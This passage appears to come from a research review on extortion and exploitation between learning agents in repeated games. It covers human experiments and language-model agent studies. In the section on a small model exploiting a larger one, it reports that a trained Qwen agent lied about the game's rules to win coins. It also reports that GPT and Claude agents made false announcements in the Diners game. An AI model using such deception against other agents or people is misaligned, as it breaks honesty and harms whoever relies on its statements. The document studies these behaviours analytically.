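The ranking also depends on who takes part. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to the chicken tournament after calculating the first results. This moved DUOS from first to third, LOLA-OM from second to fourth and the naive learner from fourth to second. Playing each entrant equally often is convenient for a tournament, but there is no reason to expect that mix of opponents elsewhere.

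### A population test

A better test would let learning rules that earn more become more common in the mix, as in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations. How well a rule does against its own copies would then matter, because a successful rule would play against them more often.

The tournament results allow a rough estimate of which learners would spread in a population playing the prisoner's dilemma. Naive learners mostly defect against each other and earn little more than 1, so a newcomer using DUOS, which would earn 3.96 against them, would spread quickly. As it spread, there would be fewer naive learners to exploit. Once nearly everyone used DUOS, its users would earn 2.93 from cooperating with each other. Every other entrant earned less than that against DUOS, with LOLA-OM highest at 2.76, M-FOS at 2.00 and the naive learner at 0.90, so none of them could spread in turn.

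On these numbers, exploitation helps a rule become common, and cooperation with its own copies keeps it common. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* summarises earlier work that found a similar pattern among fixed strategies. Extortionate strategies are powerful in individual matches but do not take over evolving populations.

The calculation leaves out the M-FOS agents trained to cooperate with each other, which earn 2.99 together. Nobody has reported how they would do against DUOS. A full test would include them, give every method the same information and training opponents, and start from many mixtures. It would also vary the payoffs, since the tournament used only one prisoner's dilemma matrix. For instance, when T + S exceeds 2R, copies of a rule that always cooperate with each other earn less than copies that take turns defecting.

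The test should also allow several rules to survive together. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) studies players who differ in how sensitively they respond to payoffs, and finds that in some stag hunts an evolving population splits into distinct types. Exploiters might persist too if new naive learners kept arriving, for example because they took little compute to train. The most useful number to measure would then be the share of naive learners an exploiter needs to earn as much as a cooperator.

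Whether exploitation pays also depends on how the learners learn. In these tournaments, each naive learner adapts to one opponent for 50 matches, so that opponent has complete control over what the learner learns. The agents in Wolfe and Plotkin's model instead follow the gradient of their payoff against the whole population. A single exploiter would have very little influence on such a learner, and would take the full loss in payoff from any cooperation it used to entice the learner. As Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) point out in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, shaping methods typically handle only two players, so most can't yet deal with this case.

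## Should the exploited side give in or resist?

Giving in is the best response to an extortioner whose strategy never changes. But if the extortioner also learns, refusing to cooperate may lead to better terms later.

### The price of refusing

Suppose that X is an extortioner with a slope of 3, and the payoffs are the standard (5, 3, 1, 0). Y earns 1.91 per round by giving in, 1 by always defecting, and 3 if X eventually agrees to mutual cooperation. Compared with giving in, Y therefore loses 0.91 in each round of refusal and gains 1.09 in each later round of mutual cooperation. If Y refuses for the first 20 rounds of a 60-round game, it gives up about 18 and could gain about 44 over the other 40 rounds. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance that X then agrees to cooperate is above 42 per cent.

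The pair as a whole has much less to gain from refusal. Refusal lowers their total from 5.64 per round to 2, while mutual cooperation would raise it only to 6. It therefore takes about ten rounds of mutual cooperation to make up for one round of refusal.

X has a strong reason to concede if it expects Y to hold out. It loses 2.73 in each round of refusal and would give up only 0.73 per round by cooperating fully. But X has to find this out, and it may prefer to wait for Y to give in.

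### People withheld cooperation from extortioners

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs were the standard matrix in units of ten cents: T = €0.50, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = €0. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

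| Program | Slope | Students | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds with an extortioner, compared with 67.7 per cent with a generous program. If the students had always cooperated, the strong extortioner would have earned €0.373.

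The financial gain from cooperating does not explain the difference, because it was similar in both cases. By switching from constant defection to constant cooperation, a student would have gained about 9 cents per round against the strong extortioner and about 8 cents against the strongly generous program. But cooperating with the extortioner meant accepting a very unequal split, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

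Withholding cooperation worked as a punishment. When students cooperated 10 per cent less with the strong extortioner program, they lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two strong programs. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3 per cent of the time with each program. By the last three, they cooperated 85.4 per cent of the time with the generous program and 33.3 per cent with the extortioner. A simulated selfish learner came to cooperate with both programs, so the fair rule matched the students' behaviour better.

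The experiment shows that people will accept lower payoffs to resist extortion, and that this can make extortion unprofitable. Because the programs never changed, the students' resistance could not make them fairer, and the experiment does not test whether an extortioner would learn to be fair.

### Why extortion won in a longer experiment

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 256 students, the same two strong programs and payoffs of (5, 3, 1, 0). They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing against a computer. Each combination of length, information and program had 32 students.

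Extortion outperformed generosity only when the game was long and the students knew they were playing a computer. In that case, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13, slightly more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

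Neither change was enough by itself. The two programs earned about the same in short games when students knew they were playing a computer. In long games where students did not know this, they cooperated less with the extortioner over time, so extra rounds alone did not lead them to give in.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness when they play against a machine. But the instructions described the opponent as a fixed computer program, so students knew that punishing it would achieve nothing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by telling some students that the computer learns from their behaviour, and others that they face a human whose strategy cannot change.

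Extortion also outperformed generosity by more than it outperformed fair cooperation. Students cooperated with the two programs at similar rates, but the generous program lost heavily to those who kept defecting. Against constant defection, it earns only 0.69, while the extortioner earns 1. Over all 500 rounds, the extortioner still earned slightly less than 3.

### The power to replace a partner

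An exploiter can also make its partners lose more by resisting. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), 167 students played for the same euro payoffs as in the 2014 experiment, this time against each other. One student in each group, the "double player", played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 of the 46 groups, the double player could replace one partner every ten rounds with a third student who was waiting. Students earned nothing while waiting.

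The double players used their power to replace partners to enforce cooperation. They replaced 51 per cent of partners who had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, compared with 17 per cent of those who had cooperated more often. The researchers classed a double player as an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10 per cent less than their partners and their less cooperative partner earned less than the more cooperative one. By this test, 13 of the 29 double players with the replacement option were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 without it.

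| Double players who could replace partners | Own payoff per interaction | Partners' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioners | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| Others | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

An exploited player can normally guarantee at least P (10 cents here) by defecting. If the player can be replaced and made to sit out, the guarantee falls to 0, so the player has reason to accept worse offers. The least cooperative partners of extortioners earned €4.59 over the whole game, compared with €7.53 for the least cooperative partners of other double players.

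Extortioners earned 5 cents more than other double players, but this is weaker evidence than the effect of the replacement option, because the researchers assigned the option at random while the students chose whether to extort. Those who did may have had more compliant partners. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents, less than the 30 cents available from mutual cooperation.

### A bonus for winning

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, studied 51 pairs of students who had equal power and the same payoffs and played 49 rounds. In 18 pairs, one chosen student could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10 per cent more than the other. In another 18 pairs, either student could win it. The remaining 15 pairs had no bonus.

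| | No bonus | One student could win it | Either could win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average payoff per player and round, without bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

Ten of the 18 chosen students beat their partner by the required margin. Their partners often defected in response, but the students who behaved like extortioners did not become fairer. When only one student could win the bonus, they became less likely to answer cooperation with cooperation in the last 19 rounds.

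Without the bonus, these students earned less than the partners of generous players in the control group, but with it they earned more. An extra €10 is worth about 20 cents per round, enough to make up for a lot of mutual defection. The average pair lost about €4 by fighting over it.

Resistance failed here even though the exploiter could adapt, because the exploiter gained from the payoff gap itself. An agent whose owner rewards it for outranking others would be similarly hard to deter.

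### When extortion is a Nash equilibrium

All these experiments used multiples of (5, 3, 1, 0), a submodular game in which mutual cooperation gives a higher average payoff than taking turns defecting. Extortion failed in some experiments and succeeded in others, so the level of temptation cannot explain the difference. The outcome may instead depend on whether exploitation forms a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

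A committed extortioner and a player who always cooperates are not in a Nash equilibrium. With a slope of 3, the extortioner earns 3.73 but could earn 5 by always defecting. The arrangement lasts only if the extortioner cannot change strategy or if the other player would punish it for taking more.

D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested this condition directly with 112 students. Their game gives only Player 2 a chance to exploit. Player 1 first decides whether to trust Player 2, in effect, though both choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation paid 4 each. The following matrix, with Player 1's payoff first, fits the thresholds they report:

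| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 does best by cooperating as long as Player 2 cooperates more than a quarter of the time. If Player 1 always cooperates and Player 2 cooperates in three quarters of rounds, Player 1 earns 3 and Player 2 earns 4.5. If Player 2 cooperates in only half, Player 1 earns 2 and Player 2 earns 5.

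Students met a new partner in each round. In one treatment, Player 1 saw only what Player 2 had done in the previous round. In the other, Player 1 saw how often Player 2 had cooperated in all earlier rounds.

This difference determines whether extortion can be an equilibrium. With the full record, Player 1 can accept a cooperation rate of 75 per cent and punish anything lower, so Player 2 has a reason to keep cooperating. With only the last action, Player 1 can't tell an occasional defection from constant defection. If Player 1 forgives every defection, Player 2 should always defect. If Player 1 punishes defection enough to prevent this, Player 2 can no longer earn more than 4.

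| Player 2s who averaged more than 4 | Last action visible | Full record visible |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing in each round | 0 of 27 | 10 of 29 |
| Submitting a strategy in advance | 0 of 27 | 17 of 29 |

Some students tried to extort their partners in both treatments, but they succeeded only when partners could see their record. When Player 1s submitted strategies for responding to a record, none insisted on full cooperation. The most common threshold was 50 per cent cooperation, and about a fifth would accept 25 per cent, a rate at which they earned no more than by defecting.

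The payoffs were the same in both treatments. Player 2's greed (T − R) was 2. Their fear (P − S) was 0, because they earned 1 whatever they did when Player 1 defected. Player 1 had fear but no greed. So the game met the submodular inequality for Player 2, the only player who could exploit the other, while T + S = 7 was below 2R = 8. Strong temptation gave Player 2 a reason to extort, but Player 1 also needed a way to enforce a limit.

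The result supports the equilibrium condition in one asymmetric game. It does not show whether the same condition distinguishes successful from failed extortion in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where both players can try to become the exploiter. Extortion did not require an equilibrium in the experiment with the known computer, because the program could not take advantage of students who gave in.

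### Teaching an extortioner to be fair

Always defecting gives a learning exploiter no reason to be fair, because the best reply to constant defection is to defect. To change what the exploiter learns, the resisting agent must reward fairness as well as punish extortion.

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) look for strategies that do this. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner earns less against it by raising the slope. The extortioner's best choice is then a slope of one, which gives both players the same payoff.

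Every generous zero-determinant strategy is unbending. Suppose that Y uses one with a slope of 2, so that Y's shortfall from mutual cooperation is always twice X's. Each player forces the payoffs onto a line, and the actual payoffs are where the lines cross. With standard payoffs, this gives:

| X's slope | X and Y earn if Y gives in | X and Y earn if Y is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
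| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 2.33 and 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 and 1.59 | 2.11 and 1.22 |

Demanding more raises X's payoff if Y gives in, but lowers it if Y is unbending. When X's slope is 3, Y loses 0.51 per round by being unbending, compared with 0.91 by always defecting. But if X doesn't lower its slope, the pair earns only 3.60 in total instead of 5.64.

Another unbending strategy, PSO Gambler, came from a search for strategies that score well in tournaments. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting a cooperator, about half the time after being exploited, and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. Its designers did not set out to resist extortion, so an agent might learn to resist just by training for high payoffs against many opponents.

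An extortioner never earns less than its opponent when T + S is above 2P, as in the standard game. When T + S is below 2P, win-stay, lose-shift is unbending and can outscore an extortioner. With payoffs (2, 1, 0, −3), for instance, an extortioner with a slope of 2 averages −0.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The extortioner still enforces its ratio, but both players earn less than P, so it loses twice as much. Any game with T + S below 2P fails the submodular inequality, so this weakness does not appear in the games where naive learners can settle into lasting exploitation.

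Unbending players can also steer opponents that don't start out extortionate. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) show that a reactive learner in the donation game earns most against one class of unbending strategies by always cooperating after the other player cooperates, if the benefit is at least 1.62 times the cost.

A gradient learner may not reach that outcome. Suppose the benefit is 2, the cost is 1, and Y plays the unbending strategy (1, 0.5, 0, 0.125) against a gradient learner X that never cooperates after a defection. If X initially returns cooperation less than a third of the time, it learns to always defect and earns 0.4, while Y earns −0.2. If X starts above one third, it learns tit-for-tat and both earn 1. Every reactive extortioner starts above one half, so Y can teach it to be fair, but a near-defector learns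 to exploit Y.

These results reverse the usual roles, since Y commits and X learns. If both hold firm, both lose.

In the first of these studies, Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds. They report that an unbending player can bring about fairness even if it learns quickly, as long as it stays partly unbending. But they tested this in a donation game, where greed equals fear and exploitation between gradient learners would not last anyway, so the result does not show that resistance would work in a submodular game.

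In a population, agents that resist extortion can limit the damage it does without converting other agents. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies a structured population of unconditional cooperators, extortioners and PSO Gamblers (the resisters) with the standard payoffs. The long-run share of PSO Gamblers stays almost constant as extortioners raise their slope, which reduces the harm extortion does to cooperation.

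### Noisy learners are harder to keep in the worse role

An agent can resist exploitation without intending to. In chicken, yielding is the best reply to an opponent that doesn't yield, so an exploited agent that learns precisely keeps yielding. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* finds that an agent that responds less sharply to payoffs can do better because it repeatedly stops yielding.

In the model, a randomly chosen player compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned. It switches with probability

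1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain from switching))

The number β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0, the player has a 50% chance of switching regardless of payoffs, while at a very high β, it switches only when this raises its payoff.

In one example, the payoffs are (T, R, P, S) = (1.5, 1, 0, 0.1), and a noisy player with β = 2 meets a sharp one with β = 16. When the noisy player is cooperating alone, it earns 0.1. Defecting would lower its payoff to 0, but the difference is so small that the player switches 45 per cent of the time when it can revise its action. After that switch, both players are defecting. The sharp player can gain 0.1 by cooperating and does so 83 per cent of the time when it is next to revise. If it switches to cooperation before the noisy player does, the roles reverse and the noisy player earns 1.5.

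The reverse change is less likely. A noisy player in the better role would lose 0.5 by cooperating, so it cooperates only 27 per cent of the time. The sharp player leaves the worse role only 17 per cent of the time. Over the long run, the noisy player averages about 0.74 and the sharp one 0.63.

A player benefits from being noisy only if the other player is sharp. Two noisy players earn about 0.62 each, because they often fail to take opposite roles, while two sharp players earn about 0.73 each. When sensitivity evolved in this game, it settled at about 5.6. Over-valuing the resource in Hawk-Dove groups has a similar effect to noise, since it also keeps an individual from accepting the worse role.

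In stag hunts where defecting is the safer choice, noise can benefit both players. Two sharp learners mostly defect, but a noisy learner sometimes cooperates, and a sharp partner may then cooperate too, which leaves both better off. As a result, populations come to contain both sharp and noisy learners.

Prisoner's dilemmas usually favour ever more sensitive learners, because the more sensitive player defects more and earns more. The exceptions are games where T − R is small compared with P − S, which is the opposite of the submodular condition. So in the prisoner's dilemmas where exploitation is most likely to last, noise is least useful for resisting it. The model's players choose single actions and do not anticipate each other's learning, but the researchers also found games that favoured limited sensitivity under four other learning rules.

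### An experiment with learners on both sides

None of this work compares giving in with resisting when both agents keep learning in a submodular game. An experiment could begin by training X to extort naive learners under the standard payoffs, then pair copies of the same X with four kinds of Y:

- a selfish learner that gives in
- an agent that defects when X takes more than a fair share and cooperates when X does not
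- an agent with a fixed generous strategy
- an agent that defects as often as the second one, but at random times.

X would stay frozen in half the runs and keep learning in the other half. If resistance teaches fairness, the second Y should eventually earn more than the first, but only when X can learn. It should also do better than the fourth, whose random defection lowers both players' rewards without giving X any information about what to change. The score must include every round from the start, since an agent that wins a fair share after a long conflict may still have lost overall.

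The researchers should repeat the test with X learning faster and slower than Y, and with an X that anticipates Y's learning. A naive X may respond to Y's resistance by defecting, while an X with a longer horizon may concede or wait for Y to give in. The payoffs should include (2, 1, 0, −1), where greed equals fear, and (2, 1, 0, −3), where an extortioner can lose to its opponent. Showing Y only X's last move in some runs and X's whole record in others would test the equilibrium condition from the trust game.

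In a further version, X would learn from many Ys at once. A single resister would then take the whole loss from refusing but have little effect on what X learns, and the others would share any benefit. Varying the proportion of resisters would show how many it takes to change X's strategy, and whether a Y would earn more by leaving the resistance to others.

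## Do language-model agents exploit one another?

A language model starts a game with habits learned from large amounts of human text and from its developer's examples of good behaviour. Its parameters stay fixed during a conversation, but it can still adapt by reading the record of earlier rounds, as do the small sequence models that other agents learned to extort within a game.

Language-model agents can end up with unequal rewards in three ways. Further training on game rewards can teach one model to exploit another, two models can already behave differently when their developers release them, or the rules can give one agent more power than the rest. Only further training closely resembles how the small agents learned in the experiments.

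### Training on game rewards makes models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open models with four to eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played three games of ten rounds:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), whose actions the researchers labelled A and B so that the models would not simply recall what they had read about the game
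- Split No-Comm, where two agents propose how many hats, books and balls to take, and each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent
- Trust-and-Split, where two agents divide ten coins after exchanging messages

In Trust-and-Split, two agents each get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors and claim a share of ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If the claims add up to more than ten coins, each agent gets a share in proportion to its claim. The pair earns most when the agent with the winning hand takes all the coins, which gives that agent 100 and the other nothing. Each agent has the winning hand half the time, so each averages 50. If both always claim all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

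When an agent with the losing hand concedes its coins, it gives up 5 and the other agent gains 50. It gives up the same amount whether or not the other agent would concede in return, so greed equals fear. Greed and fear are also roughly equal in Split No-Comm. Of the three games, only the prisoner's dilemma is submodular.

The training method, multi-agent GRPO, makes each model a naive learner. The model plays several games from the same random starting conditions. The method compares the model's reward in each game with its average reward in the others, then makes the choices that led to above-average rewards more likely. Each model trained against a current copy of itself.

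Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the mutual defection payoff and gradually fell to it. The Qwen models briefly did better in the two splitting games before becoming greedy. In Trust-and-Split, trained agents truthfully told each other which hand they held but still claimed all the coins.

This agrees with the usual result for small naive learners, which is mutual defection. The experiment does not test whether identical learners develop unequal roles, because both players shared one set of parameters.

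### A small model learns to exploit a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen agent began to earn more than its opponent, and the gap kept widening. This result is an average over three training runs.

The Qwen agent had learned to mislead its opponent about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes said that scissors beat rock and that its opponent should therefore claim fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted this. A second agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in a similar way after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

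The exploited model, GPT-OSS-120B, could have protected itself by claiming all ten coins, which guarantees an agent at least half of them whatever the other agent claims or says. Instead, it gave up coins worth 10 each to it.

This is clear evidence of exploitation by learning. The exploiter trained while the parameters of the larger model it exploited stayed fixed, which reverses the roles in the second view, where the exploiter commits to a strategy and the exploited agent adapts. The result shows that a released model can have weaknesses that another developer's agent can find through training, but not whether the exploitation would last if the larger model could train too.

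### Rewarding reciprocity during training

To prevent greedy play, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that failed Lee and colleagues' checks before their tournament. It uses each agent's advantage, A, which measures how much better the agent does from a given round onwards than it does in comparable games. Agent 1's action receives the credit

A₁ + β × γ × A₂ × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds)

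where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, the discount factor, gives recent rounds more weight. If agent 1 has been doing well, the extra term reinforces actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, it reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. Training therefore favours reciprocity. The agent also played half of its training games against earlier versions of itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the method produced agents that play much like tit-for-tat. They averaged 2.96 against copies of themselves, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. Against constant defection, such an agent loses only the first round, so over ten rounds it averages 0.9 to the defector's 1.4.

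The next table gives average rewards per round in the other two games. The cooperators follow a fixed rule in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, they are models trained on the pair's total reward, an objective that proponents of the fourth view recommend.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
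| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents, while the cooperators lost a great deal. On average, the Advantage Alignment agents also took advantage of cooperators, but training failures may explain much of this, since two of the eight training runs in each game ended in greedy play. If the agents from those two runs exploited cooperators as fully as other greedy agents did, the agents from the other six would have averaged about 43 in Trust-and-Split, and the cooperators about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still leaves a gap of about 17 between the agents and the cooperators.

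Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new selfish agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate. This matches the second view, in which selfish learners learn to cooperate with a committed reciprocator.

Separate developers might find the method hard to use because training requires both agents' rewards, although the finished agent does not need them. The method also worked only for Qwen 2.5 models. Three runs with Olmo 3, another open model, broke down and produced malformed text.

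### One Llama among four GPTs

Models can also end up with unequal payoffs without any further training. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 as released. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games, with 20 trials for each combination of game and group. In each round, the agents planned privately, took turns announcing an intended action and then chose what to do. Afterwards, they rated how much they trusted each other, and these ratings became part of their next prompt.

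Llama's largest losses came in the Diners game, where five diners split a bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Whatever the others order, switching to the expensive meal raises a diner's own payoff by 3.8 and lowers each other diner's by 1.2, so greed and fear are equal here too.

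In the first five groups below, the single minority agent announces first. In the last two groups, the two minority agents announce second and fourth.

| Group | Minority's average payoff | Majority's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Llama, 4 GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| 1 Llama, 4 Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| 1 Claude, 4 GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 GPT, 4 Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| 1 Claude, 4 Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
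| 2 Llama, 3 Claude | 0.64 | 3.34 |
| 2 Llama, 3 GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 |

In any round, a diner who orders the expensive meal earns exactly 5 more than one who orders the cheap meal, so the payoffs show how often each model ordered the cheap one. The lone Llama ordered it in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude, while the GPT and Claude majorities almost never did.

Llama did worse because it cooperated more, so this is exploitation. It could have guaranteed itself 2 per round by always ordering the expensive meal. Being in the minority does not explain the result, since a lone GPT or Claude did very well among four Llamas. When Llama announced last, its payoff fell to 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude.

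### Do the models interpret announcements differently?

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the models interpret announcements. In their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap meal when the others promise to, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive meal regardless.

The timing supports part of this account. The gap appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen the others' behaviour, so learning from earlier rounds cannot have created it. It persisted through all ten rounds.

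Other results fit less well. Shi and colleagues measured compliance as how often an agent's action matched another agent's announcement. With a lone Llama announcing first, Llama's actions matched GPT's announcements 52 per cent of the time, and GPT's matched Llama's 43 per cent of the time. But Llama did worst with Claude, whose actions matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time, while Llama's matched Claude's 55 per cent of the time. The measure also can't distinguish following an announcement from happening to choose the same action.

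The behavior of all-Llama groups also counts against the explanation. They announced the expensive meal but then nearly always ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 each. If Llama generally treated announcements as commitments, these groups should have ordered the expensive meal.

A simpler explanation is that Llama-4-Maverick is more inclined to order the cheap meal, whatever anyone announces. This can't fully explain the results, because Llama ordered the cheap meal much less often with GPT and Claude than with its own copies. Neither explanation accounts for the groups of two Llamas and three GPTs. The payoffs imply that in those groups the GPTs ordered the cheap meal about 90 per cent of the time and the Llamas about a third of the time, even though groups of five GPTs always ordered the expensive meal.

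Claude and GPT came to understand each other's announcements without becoming more cooperative. At first, both usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they honestly announced that they would order the expensive one. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

### Large gaps in two other games

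Shi and colleagues' full results for the El Farol game include some of the largest payoff gaps in their study, although they describe the gaps in this game as minimal. Each agent decides whether to go to a bar. Those who go earn 10 if fewer than half the group is there and lose 5 otherwise, while those who stay at home earn 0. In a group of one Claude agent and four Llama agents, with Claude announcing its choice last, Claude averaged 8.55 and the Llamas averaged 0.04. The Llamas almost always stayed at home, although two of the five agents could have gone and earned 10 each.

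A similar pattern appeared in a fishing game, where everyone loses their catch if the group takes more than 15 fish. A GPT announcing last among four Llamas averaged 3.83 fish, while the Llamas averaged 1.98. In the game where agents contribute to a shared pool, no gap was larger than 0.45.

These results point mainly to a fixed difference between models. In several games, this version of Llama chose the more modest action and other models took advantage of it. Nothing in the experiments changed the models' parameters, and ten rounds of feedback did not remove the Diners gap. A new version of Llama that acted differently could remove or reverse the gap. Developers have since released stronger models than those in this study, so which models won or lost matters less than the fact that they differed.

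### Copies of one model with unequal power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, used the same model for every role to remove differences between models. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each round, the agents take what they want and the remainder doubles, up to the original $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses instead. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. The group can take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it.

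The game has four versions. In the first, all agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything left. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

The next table gives equality scores for six of the eleven models, averaged over five runs. The score is the Gini-based measure that Perolat and colleagues used, and it ranges from 0.25 to 1 in a group of four.

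| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.960 | 0.874 |
| o4-mini | 0.978 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.855 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.999 | 0.932 | 0.653 | 0.551 |

Unequal power lowered equality for every model, but by very different amounts. High equality did not always mean restraint. With o4-mini as king, equality was 0.930, but the three weaker agents also took more than a sustainable share in every round, and the pool lasted an average of 1.2 rounds.

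The most unequal outcomes were also bad for the exploiter. The GPT-4o-mini agent acting as king took almost everything in the first round, and the pool collapsed. The equality score and total payoff imply that the king earned about 25 over the whole game and the others about 6 each. When the agents had equal power, each earned about 258.

GPT-5's boss earned more by exploiting the workers less severely. It took more than an equal share in every round, but the pool lasted all twelve rounds in every run. The boss earned about 294 and each worker about 216, compared with 231 for each agent under equal power.

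Borah also tested whether the words "king" and "peasant" caused the behaviour. With neutral role names, GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool and GPT-4o still preserved it, so the rules seem to matter more than the names.

A comparison with people is less informative because the people, in an earlier experiment, played only once. A king who plays once earns most by taking everything. The models had up to eleven more rounds to play after the first, which gave them a selfish reason to take less. The human kings took an average of $18.16, close to GPT-4o's first-round average of $17.40 and far below GPT-4o-mini's $72.60.

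The near-perfect equality under equal power is weak evidence against the first view. Borah set the models to always choose their most likely response, so copies with the same instructions and history would tend to act alike and had little chance to drift into different roles. The models were not trained on the game, and the differences in the other versions come from the rules and from how each model uses its power.

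### Selfish strategies spread in larger groups

A population's behaviour can change even if the models stay the same, because users can switch to whatever earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a selfish or group-serving strategy in words and then write it as code. This gave them 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

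They then simulated 512 users who played in groups of 4 or 64. Users compared their payoffs with those of others and tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone who had earned more. After about 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
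| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is total reward on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some, by chance, consist entirely of group-minded users, who earn a lot and so encourage others to copy them. A group of 64 is much less likely to consist entirely of such users.

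In the public goods game, larger groups also increase the temptation to defect. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the change comes from group size and how much from the stronger temptation to defect.

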